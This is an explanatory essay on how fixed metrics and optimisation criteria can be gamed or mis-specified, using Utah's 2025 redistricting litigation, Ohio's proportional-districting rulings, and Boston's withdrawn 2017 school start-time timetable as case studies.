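League of Women Voters of Utah's *Reply in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* compares S.B. 1011 to a law that openly ordered mapmakers to draw only districts likely to elect Republicans. The comparison is slightly overstated, because some maps with a Democratic seat pass. But an open order would let mapmakers choose the all-Republican map that best met the neutral criteria, whereas the partisan bias test works against those criteria. Among Trende's maps, those with fewer divided counties, more compact districts and fewer disconnected districts were more likely to fail. This is probably because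 following county lines and drawing compact districts keeps Salt Lake County's Democrats together, and a map has to separate them to pass.

This puts S.B. 1011 in conflict with the rest of the statute it amended. The ranked criteria remained in force, so a mapmaker still had to divide as few cities and counties as practicable, but almost every map that did this well would fail the new test. An optimiser given both instructions would have to find one of the rare maps that satisfy both, or comply less fully with the neutral criteria. The phrase "to the greatest extent practicable" could make the second option look lawful, because a mapmaker could argue that dividing fewer cities and counties was not practicable for a map that also had to pass the new test.

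The court had three maps to choose from. The challengers took Map 1 from Chen's ensemble and made small adjustments. They made Map 2 by removing unnecessary city and county divisions from Map C, which left about 85 percent of residents in their Map C districts.

| | Map C | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic-leaning districts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Republican share in the least Republican district | 56% | 43% | 47% |
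| Partisan bias test | passes | fails | passes |
| Mean-median difference, in points | 1.45 | −5.82 | −2.38 |
| RMD test, using all of Chen's maps | fails | passes | fails |
| Efficiency gap | 11.7% Republican | 2.4% Democratic | 0.8% Democratic |

Map 2 is an exception, with a Democratic-leaning district that is much more competitive than the one on Map 1. It passes the partisan bias test and fails the mean-median test by less than half a point. A Legislature that wanted to keep its tests and still allow a competitive seat might have found a similar map.

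With only four districts, one close race can move the efficiency gap by 25 percentage points. Warshaw reduced this risk by averaging the gap over several past elections. His figure for Map C counts Evan McMullin, an independent who ran for the Senate in 2022, as the Democrats' candidate. When Michael Barber, a political scientist testifying for the Legislature, left that race out, Map C's gap rose from 11.7 to 18.06 percent, both in the Republicans' favour.

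### The county missing from the code

Gibson still had to decide what "unduly" meant. She adopted the Ohio Supreme Court's reading, under which favouritism is undue when it exceeds what neutral criteria would produce given where the state's voters live. An ensemble of computer-drawn maps can be used to estimate that amount, but the estimate depends on the instructions in the code that draws them.

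Barber's ensemble of 50,000 maps shows how much one instruction can matter. He reported that his program minimised county divisions, but it did so for only 28 of Utah's 29 counties because he had left Salt Lake County out of the program's definition of a county. That county has too many people for one district, so every map must divide it at least once. The exemption meant the program could divide it any number of times without worsening its score.

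The program therefore put the dividing lines there. It split Salt Lake County among four districts in 63.6 percent of the maps and among three in another 34.4 percent. Fewer than 2 percent used only two districts, the minimum that equal population required. Barber knew that this was the one county with a large concentration of Democrats, and he described its treatment as intentional. The program had no partisan data, but the gap in its instructions led it to crack Democratic voters repeatedly. About half of his maps had a Democratic seat, compared with nearly all of Chen's.

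An analyst who saw only the stated criteria would not notice this. Barber's ensemble had a median of four county divisions, only one more than Chen's, and one could accurately describe the method as using no election results. The exemption was visible in the code and the maps.

Trende's two sets of 100,000 maps had a larger version of the same fault. He told his program to ignore the boundaries of five counties, including Salt Lake, although he stated in his report that the program divided each county only once. In his first set, the most common number of county divisions was eight, and nearly half of the maps had at least one district in disconnected pieces. Chen explained that a program that ignores county lines mixes voters from different places until each district resembles the state as a whole. In Utah, such a district is safely Republican.

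Disconnected districts were associated with a similar skew. In Trende's first set, 34.5 percent of the maps with no disconnected districts gave Republicans every seat, compared with 75 percent of the maps in which all four districts were disconnected.

Changing the settings could also change whether Map C passed. Trende had tested Map C for partisan intent by checking whether its least Republican district fell in the middle 95 percent of his simulated maps. Map C passed, but it failed when Chen kept only the simulated maps with four or fewer county divisions. It also failed the RMD test when Chen kept only those with six or fewer divisions, or only those with a Polsby-Popper score of at least 0.33. Someone who wanted Map C to pass could have chosen a loose ensemble without changing the map.

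The number of maps can also be misleading. Barber's 50,000 maps included only 14,668 different ones, and one appeared 113 times in a row. Some copying is normal with sequential Monte Carlo, and Barber argued that a repeated map had done well on the criteria and should count for more. But he had also limited population differences to 0.1 percent, using software that can't divide precincts. Trende, his fellow witness, warned that a limit this tight leaves the software with too few ways to draw a map, which would explain the heavy repetition.

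The choice of election data also affects how often a Democratic seat appears. DeFord and colleagues found one on fewer than 6 percent of their 100,000 random Utah maps, while Chen found one on more than 99.9 percent of his. They used a Senate race in which Republicans had won over 71 percent of the vote, and Chen used an average of 17 contests in which Democrats had about 34 percent. Their program also predated this case and did not follow Proposition 4's ranking of criteria. Both they and Chen could describe their maps as random and neutral, but a court that saw only one set would get a very different idea of what is normal in Utah than if it had seen only the other.

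### Objections to Chen's ensemble

The Legislature's side also criticised Chen's maps, partly because his code was proprietary. But he had given the code to the other experts, and the Legislature's lawyers did not question him about any specific error in it.

Barber objected that Chen's maps kept producing a district made of the cities in northern Salt Lake County. Chen attributed this to the criteria. Two cities at the southern end of the county, Bluffdale and Draper, extend into Utah County, so a program that avoids dividing cities and counties will tend to join the south of Salt Lake County to Utah County and leave the northern cities together. His program also did not allow the Great Salt Lake to be the only link between two parts of a district, which makes a northern district more likely.

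The lawyers also suggested that partisan information might have entered Chen's program through the communities of interest it tried to preserve. Members of the public had proposed some of these communities, and a few of their comments mentioned local politics. Chen had not read the comments. Barber agreed that there were few such comments and that none contained election or registration data. Communities of interest also rank low in Proposition 4, so they would seldom have changed where the program drew a line.

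Trende objected that the maps were "too compact for what real people were thinking". This is a real difficulty with ensembles, because a person might accept a fourth county division for a good reason that isn't coded into any program. If every simulated map has the minimum number of divisions, many maps drawn by hand in good faith will look like outliers. Chen's ensemble would probably be too strict a baseline in a state whose law merely encouraged compact districts and whole counties.

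But Proposition 4 requires mapmakers to meet its criteria to the greatest extent practicable, rather than merely encouraging them to, and Chen's maps show what was practicable. The looser sets he filtered from Trende's maps led to the same conclusion about Map C, so the result does not depend on requiring exactly three county divisions. Gibson accepted Chen's ensemble as the only one that followed the law's criteria.

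### The case for fixed tests

A judge had to weigh the work of six experts and more than a quarter of a million simulated maps to reach this conclusion, so the Legislature had a fair point that maps should be easier to check. The Utah Senate's press release *Proposed Redistricting Standards Bill Now Include Three Tests* (2025) promised clear, objective tests that would shorten litigation and treat both parties alike. In it, the bill's sponsor, Brady Brammer, objected to evaluations that worked like "a Rorschach test". His House counterpart, Norman Thurston, said everybody would be able to test their own maps, Deseret News reported.

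Anyone with election results and a spreadsheet can calculate partisan bias and the mean-median difference, and two people who use the same index should get the same answer. The tests also name no party, so they would work against Republicans in a Democratic-dominated state where Republican voters were similarly concentrated.

The ensemble test is much weaker in this respect. S.B. 1011 specifies the sampling method and the minimum number of maps, but it leaves whoever writes the program to turn the "legal and geometric criteria" into code, and the experts in this case did so in incompatible ways. A future court applying S.B. 1011 would still have to decide whether the code should treat Salt Lake County as a county.

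KPCW's *The arguments over Utah's redistricting now hinge on how to judge a gerrymander* (2025) reports how the Legislature's lawyer, Tyler Green, defended its choice of tests at the hearing of 4 November. He argued that political scientists can weigh many measures because they are not writing laws, which must be "administrable and easily applied". He added that every test is disputed, and that the academic literature gave the Legislature enough support for the ones it chose. Proposition 4 itself mentions measures of partisan symmetry.

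Green also said that the Legislature was doing what the court had asked. Gibson had written in her August ruling that Proposition 4's language was general and that the Legislature kept discretion to choose the best data and methods. The press release went further and said she had invited lawmakers to define the criteria. Gibson rejected this in November. She explained that her remark was part of her reasoning for holding that Proposition 4 did not take away the Legislature's power over redistricting, and that she had not found the standard unclear or asked for a new law.

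The August passage partly supports the Legislature. A lawmaker could reasonably read it as permission to name preferred methods, but it is much harder to read it as permission to stop judges from using others. The challengers' lawyer, Aseem Mulji, relied on that distinction, accepting that the Legislature could say which tests it thought best but not that it could make them exclusive.

The argument for a fixed test is also weaker because, as Kaplow points out, rules suit situations that come up often, and Utah normally draws its congressional map only once every ten years. Holding one careful trial per map is therefore practical. The few people who draw these maps are experts with good software, and a rule announced in advance gives them a precise target.

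The Legislature's own experts did not want to rely on one or two cut-offs. Barber recommended using several suitable measures together and comparing each with a neutral ensemble. Katz opposed sharp numerical thresholds and had declined to apply the mean-median difference in an earlier case because one party dominated the state. Trende had told legislators that the partisan bias test was more useful for chambers with many districts. Yet S.B. 1011 applied that test only to the four-seat congressional map and exempted the Legislature's own districts, which, according to Warshaw, would have failed it.

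That exemption is strong evidence against the claim of neutrality. A legislature that valued symmetry for its own sake would have had good reason to apply the test first to the maps where its adviser thought it worked best.

### A map and a test on the same day

The partisan bias test shaped the search for a map before it became law. Trende sent the Legislature at least ten maps, all of which passed the test, with a sheet of results for each. The two chairs of the redistricting committee chose five to publish. Trende had drawn three of the maps by hand, starting from the 2021 map that quartered Salt Lake County. Two of these divided the county from north to south, and one of them became Map C. The third kept the north of the county together, and the chairs did not publish it.

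Trende drew the maps in Dave's Redistricting App with each precinct's partisan lean on the screen. He said the figures were too old to be useful. Gibson didn't accept this, partly because one of the chairs, Senator Scott Sandall, had criticised a citizen's map for being drawn with the same program. She found that the Legislature had broken Proposition 4's ban on considering partisan data.

She also concluded that Map C favoured Republicans unduly and on purpose. Its least Republican district was more Republican than the corresponding district on 99.97 percent of Chen's maps. Measured against the same maps, it also failed S.B. 1011's own RMD test for partisan purpose, scoring higher than 99.99 percent of them. An outlier like this can't show intent by itself, but the court also had evidence of how people made and chose the map.

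On 10 November 2025 Gibson issued preliminary injunctions against S.B. 1011 and Map C. These are temporary orders, and to get one, challengers need to show only that they are likely to win. She found that the new tests probably violated the voters' right to reform their government, and left the final decision for later in the case. Under her order the Legislature may still argue that partisan bias is the best available measure, but it can't require the court to agree.

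Utah's lieutenant governor needed a map that same day to prepare for the 2026 elections, so Gibson adopted one herself. She chose Map 1 over Map 2 because it did better on most of the measures she trusted and because Map 2 had started out as Map C. The November 2025 order requires Map 1 for the congressional election on 3 November 2026. It also applies to later elections unless the Legislature validly enacts another map or an appellate court orders otherwise. In February 2026 the Utah Supreme Court dismissed an appeal for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not rule on whether S.B. 1011 is constitutional.

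## Ohio's rule that seats should match statewide votes

Ohio's constitution compares seats with the votes people have actually cast, unlike Utah's tests, which used a hypothetical tied election. Article XI, section 6 tells the Ohio Redistricting Commission to attempt a state legislative plan that is compact and not "drawn primarily to favor or disfavor a political party". According to the text in Justia's *Ohio Constitution*, the proportion of districts whose voters favour each party must also "correspond closely to the statewide preferences of the voters of Ohio". The commission calculates both figures from statewide partisan elections in the previous ten years.

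Everyone in the litigation agreed that Republicans had won 54 percent of the vote in those elections and Democrats 46 percent, according to Court News Ohio's *New Ohio Legislative District Maps Unconstitutional*. The target was therefore about 54 Republican and 45 Democratic seats in the 99-seat House, and 18 and 15 in the 33-seat Senate. However, the clause doesn't say how strongly voters must favour a party before a district counts as that party's, and the commission counted any margin, however small.

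### Just over 50 percent

The commission had five Republican members and two Democrats in 2022. Its first plan, from September 2021, favoured Republicans in 85 of the 132 districts. The state's supreme court rejected that plan by four votes to three on 12 January 2022 and gave the commission ten days to draw a new one.

Ray DiRossi and Blake Springhetti, who worked for the Republican leaders of the legislature, drew the replacement. They started from the rejected plan, chose districts that leaned slightly Republican, and moved the lines until those districts leaned slightly Democratic. DiRossi told the commission that once he had a district's Republican share under 50 percent and everything else balanced, "I would move on to another district".

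This is hill climbing by hand, with a score that rises only when a district crosses 50 percent. It produces a cluster of Democratic districts just over the line. It also removes the narrow Republican districts, since those are the easiest to convert. The same pattern appeared in the commission's next plan, which matched the target on paper:

| | Plan of 22 January | Plan of 24 February |
|---|---|---|
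| House districts counted as Republican and Democratic | 57 and 42 | 54 and 45 |
| Senate districts counted as Republican and Democratic | 20 and 13 | 18 and 15 |
| House districts 50 to 51 percent Democratic | 12 | 5 |
| House districts 51 to 52 percent Democratic | 2 | 14 |
| Republican share in the closest Republican House district | 52.6% | 52.7% |

In the February plan, seven of the 15 Democratic Senate districts were also between 50 and 52 percent Democratic, while the closest Republican district was 54.3 percent Republican.

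A made-up state with ten equal districts shows why narrow districts are so useful to a Republican mapmaker who has to meet such a target. Democrats have 46 percent of the vote under both plans:

| | Narrow plan | Secure plan |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic share in five districts | 50.5% | 58% |
| Democratic share in the other five | 41.5% | 34% |
| Districts counted as Democratic | 5 | 5 |
| Democratic seats after a two-point swing to Republicans | 0 | 5 |
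| Democratic seats after a two-point swing to Democrats | 5 | 5 |

By this count, the plans are equally good for Democrats. Raising a district's Democratic share from 49.5 to 50.5 percent adds a seat, but raising it from 50.5 to 58 adds nothing. A mapmaker who wants Republicans to win as often as possible will therefore stop just above 50 percent.

### Three rulings and a moving line

In *League of Women Voters of Ohio v. Ohio Redistricting Comm*, decided on 7 February 2022, the Supreme Court of Ohio struck down the January plan. The majority called it "absurd on its face" to label a district "Democratic-leaning" when its Democratic vote share was 50.03 percent. If Republicans won half of the 12 closest districts, they would have 63 House seats, one more than the Senate president had expected from the original plan. The majority allowed competitive districts but required the commission either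 to leave them out of the count or to allocate them to the parties in close proportion to the statewide vote.

The majority also found that the commission had intended to favour Republicans, partly because the commission had refused to swap two House districts in Hamilton County between Senate districts. The swap would have created another Democratic-leaning Senate seat without breaking any other rule, and the mapmakers never explained what prevented it. The January plan's 20 Republican Senate seats were exactly the number needed to override a governor's veto.

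The February plan had only five House districts in the range the court had criticised, but 14 in the next percentage point up. On 16 March the Supreme Court of Ohio rejected this plan too, holding that districts up to 52 percent Democratic were also too close to "favor" the party. Excluding all 26 such districts across both chambers left 72 Republican and 34 Democratic ones, so Republicans had 67.9 percent of the remainder. In the original plan, they had 64.4 percent of all districts, including the close ones.

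Michael Latner, an expert for the challengers, estimated that under the February plan a two-point swing to Republicans would give them 74 percent of House seats, while the same swing to Democrats would gain them no seats. Jonathan Rodden, also an expert for the challengers, calculated that Democrats would need an eight-point swing to win a one-seat majority in the House.

The new 52 percent threshold did not remove the incentive. If a mapmaker raised all 26 excluded districts to 52.1 percent, those districts would count again, and the Republican share would fall from 67.9 to 54.5 percent. Excluding close districts also lets a mapmaker divide the secure districts 54 to 46 and then tilt every excluded district slightly towards one party. The seat count would not reveal such a plan, though the constitution's separate ban on partisan intent might prohibit it. Allocating close districts proportionally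 would prevent this, but someone would still have to decide which districts were close.

### What the dissenters said

Justices Sharon Kennedy and Pat DeWine thought the February plan did exactly what the constitution required. They argued that a district whose voters prefer a party by even the smallest margin still favours that party. Justice Patrick Fischer, writing separately about the January plan, noted that the text does not qualify "favour" with "substantially" or "significantly". Kennedy and DeWine also accused the majority of changing its standard, because it had objected to districts below 51 percent in February and below 52 percent in March. All three thought the court had no power to strike down these plans for breaching section 6 alone.

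The complaint about the moving line is fair, because the commission had to meet a threshold that the court had not announced. The commission's supporters also noted that the February plan had as many districts between 50 and 51 percent as the plan drawn for the commission's two Democrats.

The dissenters blamed the narrow margins on geography, because Ohio's Democrats live mostly in a few cities. Michael Barber, an expert for the Republican side, estimated that mapmakers could draw only five Democratic House districts outside the six most urban counties. To reach 45 seats, Democrats would need 40 of the 41 districts in those counties, where about four voters in ten are Republicans. Spreading Democratic voters over that many districts makes some margins thin. The dissenters added that much of rural Ohio has too few Democrats to draw a narrowly Republican district.

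Geography probably explains some of the imbalance. The challengers' preferred alternative had fewer Democratic-leaning districts than the February plan, which suggests that they also found it hard to draw the full number of those districts with safer margins. But geography doesn't explain why the January plan's mapmakers stopped as soon as a district crossed 50 percent, or why they left Hamilton County unchanged.

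The efficiency gap didn't reveal the problem either. Barber found that it favoured Democrats in both chambers under the February plan. The measure counts almost no wasted votes for a party that wins a district with 50.5 percent, so a cluster of narrow Democratic wins looks like a Democratic advantage.

### Counting chances instead of districts

A mapmaker gains less from the jump at 50 percent if each district is counted by each party's chance of winning it. A district that Democrats have a 54 percent chance of winning adds 0.54 to their total and 0.46 to the Republicans'. A party's *expected seats* is the sum of its chances across all districts.

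Kosuke Imai, a political scientist testifying for the challengers, did something close to this for the January plan. He checked who would have won each House district in each of nine statewide elections from 2016 to 2020. Republicans would have carried District 52 in four of the nine, so he counted it as 4/9 of a Republican seat and 5/9 of a Democratic one. The plan's total was 61.6 Republican seats, compared with the commission's 57. The 5,000 plans Imai generated by computer averaged 58.9 Republican seats, and none reached 61.6.

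This comparison separates geography from the mapmakers' choices better than the commission's count does. Even the average simulated plan was several seats above the proportional target, which supports the dissenters' point about where Democrats live. The January plan added another 2.7 seats. By the commission's count, the plan was more proportional than most of Imai's simulations, so the dissenters argued that it could not be an outlier. The majority found Imai's evidence compelling but said it didn't need to endorse his method.

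The ten-district example shows how a probability curve could do the same job. A footnote in *A Computational Approach to Measuring Vote Elasticity and Competitiveness* (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2020) describes a forecasting model that gives a party roughly an 18 percent chance of winning a district that leans five points against it and an 82 percent chance in one that leans five points its way. If those chances apply at 45 and 55 percent of the vote, and a cumulative normal curve is fitted through both points, a party has about a 54 percent chance of winning a district with 50.5 percent of the vote and a 93 percent chance with 58 percent. Democrats can then expect 3.0 seats under the narrow plan and 4.7 under the secure one, although a simple count gives them five under both.

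Someone still has to choose the curve. On this one, twenty districts with a Democratic vote share of 52 percent count as about 13 Democratic seats. On a steeper curve that reaches 82 percent at that vote share, they count as about 16. A party that wants to pass off narrow districts as Democratic will argue for the steeper curve.

Imai's method avoids choosing a curve, but its results depend heavily on which past elections are used. For each election, it assigns the whole district to whichever party would have won more than 50 percent of the vote, so a district that Democrats would have carried by a handful of votes in all nine elections counts as a full Democratic seat. DeFord and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement about which elections to use. Past legislative races are the most direct evidence, but incumbents and uncontested seats distort them. Statewide races avoid this problem,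 but an analyst then has to justify using some of them and not others. Ohio's constitution limits the choice to statewide partisan races, and the mapmakers for both parties agreed to use only those from 2016 onwards.

An expected seat count also does not show how much the result could vary. The narrow plan's three expected Democratic seats come mostly from five districts that a statewide swing would move together, so Democrats are more likely to win five seats or none than three. A plan with three completely safe Democratic districts has the same expected total. A court that cares about this difference would need to examine the results under several swings as well as the average.

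### Rules that reward close districts

The Ohio dissenters called highly competitive districts "laudable in a democracy", and several states have told mapmakers to create them. Mapmakers can exploit this goal in a similar way. If a law counts every district between 45 and 55 percent as competitive, a district at 54.9 percent counts as much as one at 50, whichever party is ahead. Ohio's February plan would have scored well under such a law because of its 19 narrow House districts, even though Democrats led on paper in all of them.

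DeFord and colleagues show that a mapmaker can pack voters and still score well on competitiveness. Suppose party A has 68 percent of the vote in a state with ten districts. A plan that gives A 48 percent in five districts and 88 percent in the other five has five competitive districts, but it packs so many of A's voters into the safe districts that A wins only half the seats.

States have defined competitiveness in very different ways:

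- Colorado's voters approved a rule in 2018 that mapmakers should maximise the number of districts with a "reasonable potential" to change parties at least once a decade. DeFord and colleagues point out that a party with only a 13 percent chance at each election would have about an even chance of winning at least one of five. A fairly safe seat could therefore qualify, although the calculation treats the elections as independent.
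- New Jersey's legislature considered counting a district as competitive if it was within five points of the state average. Democrats had about 57 percent of the vote there, so the band would have run from 52 to 62 percent and every competitive district would have had a Democratic majority. The proposal failed.
- Missouri's 2018 amendment asked for an efficiency gap as close to zero as practicable, both at the expected vote and after every whole-point swing of up to five points either way.

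Missouri's rule limits the number of close districts. An efficiency gap of zero requires a party's seat share to change by two points for every one-point change in its vote share. Between the two extreme swings, its vote share changes by ten points, so its seat share must change by 20 points. Only districts where the party's vote share is between 45 and 55 percent can change hands over that range, so about one-fifth of the seats must be close and the rest safe. In Missouri's 163-seat House, the rule would require 32 or 33 close districts and at least 130 safe ones. DeFord and colleagues applied the same formula to Utah's four congressional seats and found that it would allow no close districts.

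They then tested how far a search could raise the simpler measure, the number of districts with vote shares between 45 and 55 percent, using votes from the 2016 presidential election. For each of five states, they first generated a neutral ensemble of maps without partisan data. Next, they used hill climbing, with a million attempts to move a single precinct across a district boundary. One version rejected any move that reduced the number of competitive districts. The other accepted moves that brought the districts' vote shares closer to the 45 to 55 percent band overall.

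In Georgia, the enacted congressional map had two competitive districts out of 14. Maps in the neutral ensemble averaged 2.6 and never had more than eight, but the second version of the search found a map in which all 14 were competitive. Such a map could give Republicans the near-sweep that Roberts described in *Rucho*, because they had 52.7 percent of the statewide two-party vote. The number of Republican seats varied among the maps the search found, but it tended to rise with the number of competitive districts. In Wisconsin's state senate, the number of Democratic seats tended to rise instead.

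These searches ignored the Voting Rights Act and county lines and allowed fairly loose compactness, so a lawful Georgia map might not reach 14 competitive districts. The results also depended on the search method. In Massachusetts, the version of the search that made all 14 Georgia districts competitive never found a map with more than one competitive congressional district, although the neutral ensemble contained maps with two. DeFord and colleagues recommend testing any proposed rule on a state's own voters in each redistricting cycle, and advise against writing a detailed formula into a constitution. Testing would have exposed the Missouri and New Jersey problems in advance, but it would help less in Ohio, where the formula was loose and the commission could choose how to read it.

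### The 2022 election and the current maps

The commission never produced a plan that satisfied the court. The Supreme Court of Ohio rejected a fourth plan in April 2022. The commission then resubmitted a plan the court had already rejected, and the court rejected it again. The League of Women Voters, which had brought one of the cases, records that the legislative elections went ahead under unconstitutional maps.

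A federal court had ordered Ohio to use the February plan because time was running out. The plan's count gave Republicans 54 of the 99 House seats, but in November 2022, a good year for Republicans in Ohio, they won 67. At least 13 districts that the commission had labelled Democratic therefore elected Republicans. Latner's two-point swing would have given Republicans about 73 seats, so the result was much closer to his warning than to the plan's count.

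In September 2023 the commission unanimously adopted new maps. Because members of both parties voted for them, Ohio's constitution keeps them in force until 2031 unless a court invalidates them. By the League's account, the maps give Republicans an advantage in about 62 percent of House seats and 70 percent of Senate seats, well above the party's 54 percent of the earlier vote. The court dismissed the remaining cases in November 2023, as State Court Report's *League of Women Voters Ohio et al. v. Ohio Redistricting Commission* notes. A year later, voters rejected an initiative that would have replaced the politicians on the commission with citizens. Ballotpedia's *Ohio Citizens Redistricting Commission Amendment (2024)* shows that the initiative kept the phrase "correspond closely" and again set no minimum margin for counting a district as favouring a party.

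## Boston's school timetable and the choice of weights

In Boston, the officials who set the goals and the researchers who ran the search all wanted a better school timetable, whereas the mapmakers in Utah and Ohio were serving a party's interests. Boston's December 2017 timetable did very well on the district's announced goals, but parents objected so strongly that the district withdrew it about two weeks later.

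Boston's school buses drop off children at one school and then collect children for another, so the schools start at staggered times, roughly 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 a.m. In a district survey cited in *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), parents and staff most often preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30. Giving every school such a time would take far more buses, and transport already used more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget. As a result, 73 percent of secondary students started at or before 8 a.m., which the American Academy of Pediatrics considers too early for teenagers, and a third of elementary pupils didn't finish until 4:10 p.m.

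### Buses first, then start times

Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin (2019), in *Optimizing schools’ start time and bus routes*, describe the model they built for Boston at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One part plans bus routes for a given timetable, in four steps:

1. Assign each student to a bus stop within walking distance, using as few stops as possible.
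2. Link the stops into trips for each school. Do this several times, so that some versions use fewer buses and others give shorter rides.
3. Choose one version for each school so that buses can go from school to school with little waste.
4. Give every bus its list of trips for the day.

The third step matters because the best routes for one school may leave its buses in the wrong place for the next. In the researchers' tests, results improved by 20 percent when the program could choose between two sets of routes for each school.

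The program's routes for Boston's existing timetable needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes that staff had drawn by hand. The researchers estimated that the change could save $10 million to $15 million a year. The district removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Louisville, Kentucky, was less cautious in 2023, when it used a contractor's software to cut its routes from 730 to 600. News reports called the result a "transportation disaster". *AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, attributed the trouble to the decision to cut so many routes rather than to the software.

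The other part of Boston's model chooses start times. Three possible times for each of 125 schools give more than 10⁵⁹ timetables, far too many to plan routes for each. *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019), a preprint of the same paper, explains the shortcut. For every pair of schools and every pair of start times, the program calculates how easily one bus could serve both schools, allowing for the time it would spend empty or waiting. The transport cost of a timetable is the sum over all pairs:

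```
cost = sum of c(S, t, S′, t′) over all pairs of schools S and S′
```

Here t and t′ are the two schools' start times. The sum is a proxy for the number of buses. Other goals are added as penalties, for example one for each teenager who starts early, and someone has to decide how much each penalty counts.

The search is a form of hill climbing. The program picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while keeping the other schools' times fixed, and repeats this with new random picks until nothing improves. On invented districts, changing one school at a time gave nearly optimal results if the search ran several times from random starting points. For Boston, the researchers found start times that would need only 450 buses.

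They also tried to optimise for the preferences parents gave in a survey. Raising the preference score even slightly required many more buses, and parents at the same school often disagreed. The score was also a doubtful proxy for what parents wanted, because fewer families had answered the survey at schools with more disadvantaged students, so maximising it would have favoured the families who responded.

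### Approved and withdrawn within weeks

The Boston School Committee, which governs the district, unanimously approved the reform in early December 2017, and the district released the new times on 7 December. The new schedule changed the hours of 105 of the 125 schools, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later, WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported. The Mendell Elementary School's day would end at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10.

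This was a big improvement by the district's own measures. The share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27 percent to over 94 percent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. would fall from 33 to 15 percent. If the high schools gave up the early buses, other schools had to take them, and officials told GBH, in *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017), that elementary schools had to move earlier to keep transport costs in check.

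Many parents supported later start times for high schools but couldn't collect a five-year-old at two in the afternoon. After-school care for two children at one YMCA already cost more than $700 a month. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours. About 200 opponents went to a School Committee meeting, and nearly 9,000 people signed a petition. Michelle Wu, president of the City Council, threatened to vote against the school budget.

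Some families were pleased, especially those with teenagers. But on 22 December Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the timetable. He wrote that the changes had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", in a letter that the Dorchester Reporter printed in full in *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*. The district kept the routing program. The researchers' January 2019 preprint still described the start times as under review at the request of parent groups, although the district had dropped the plan a year earlier.

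### What the score left out

On the day of the withdrawal, the Boston Globe published an opinion piece that blamed school officials, not the algorithm, for the timetable. One of its signatories, Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab, later met the researchers and partly changed his mind. His article *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* lists the researchers' goals: more sleep for teenagers, young children home before dark, support for pupils with special needs, lower costs and greater equity.

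Nothing on that list measures how far a school's hours would move. So two timetables could score the same on everything except buses, even if one changed the Mendell's hours by 15 minutes and the other by 135. The researchers told Ito they could have added constraints against outliers, such as schools that finished at 1:30. They knew some families at every school would dislike any change, but they had not expected so many to protest.

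The measures the district published made this worse. Letting the Mendell out at 3:55 would have removed its pupils from the count of those finishing after 4 p.m., just as letting them out at 1:55 would. If the model scored finishing times the same way, only bus costs determined how much earlier than 4 p.m. a school would finish. Ohio's mapmakers used a similar threshold at 50 percent of the vote, but they did so knowingly.

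So the fault lay in the list of criteria, and probably not in the search. The Henderson School is a harder case. It teaches children of all ages, many with special medical needs, and its start time moved from 8:30 to 7:15. The district had promised later starts for high schools and exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils, so two of its stated goals should have protected the Henderson. Either those goals carried too little weight against the savings on buses, or nobody had coded them to cover a school with every age group. Someone reading the list of largest changes would have noticed the problem.

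According to the researchers, a vocal minority blocked a fairer timetable. Under the existing one, elementary schools started later in richer neighbourhoods, and poorer teenagers tended to start earlier than others. The researchers showed Ito a photograph of protesting parents, nearly all of them white, in a district where about 15 percent of families are white. Ito concluded that people would have agreed the new timetable was better on the whole if they had understood its goals. The district's analysis also found no link between the size of the changes and race or income.

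That may be right about the average family. But a photograph shows only who came to one protest, and the NAACP also opposed the plan. The same change in school hours also causes much less hardship for a parent who can work from home than for one with fixed working hours. The NAACP was talking about this hardship, which the equity analysis left out because it counted only the changes in hours.

### A compromise that no weights can find

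With disruption on the list, the district would still have had to decide how much it mattered. The obvious method is a weighted sum, which can fail even when every criterion is included and accurately measured.

Suppose the district has three timetables and scores each from 0 to 10, first on teenagers' sleep and then on convenience for families. A scores (10, 0), B scores (4, 4) and C scores (0, 10). All three are Pareto-optimal, so nothing beats B on both criteria. A weighted sum gives sleep a weight w between 0 and 1 and gives convenience the remaining 1 − w:

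| Weight on sleep | A (10, 0) | B (4, 4) | C (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

B scores 4 whatever the weight. A scores 10w and C scores 10(1 − w). These two scores add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5, and B never wins. If B had scored 6 on both criteria, it would have won at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph of the two criteria, the compromise can win outright only if it lies beyond the straight line that joins the extremes. A district that tried hundreds of weights would keep getting A and C, and might conclude that no compromise existed.

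One argument for ignoring B is that if the district used A in half the years and C in the other half, both criteria would average 5, which is better than B offers on either. Boston's 1990 rules similarly required schools to rotate through the three start times every five years, but the district never enforced them, and most schools kept the times they got in 1990. A good average over decades also does little for parents whose child is in elementary school during a five-year period with a bad start time.

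The effect of the weights also depends on the units. Suppose one timetable saves $5 million a year and gives teenagers 20 more minutes of sleep, while another saves $3 million and gives them 50 minutes. An analyst who weights the two criteria equally and counts in millions of dollars and minutes scores the first 25 and the second 53. If the analyst keeps the same weights but counts sleep in hours, the scores become 5.33 and 3.83, and the first timetable wins.

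A common fix is to rescale each criterion so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The two timetables then tie at 1 each. But suppose someone adds a third, which costs an extra $7 million and also gives 50 minutes of sleep. Nobody would choose it, since the second timetable gives the same sleep for less money. But adding it widens the range of savings from $2 million to $12 million, so the first timetable's advantage on savings shrinks from one point to a sixth of a point. The second timetable now wins by 1.83 to 1. An adviser could therefore determine the winner by choosing which inferior option to include.

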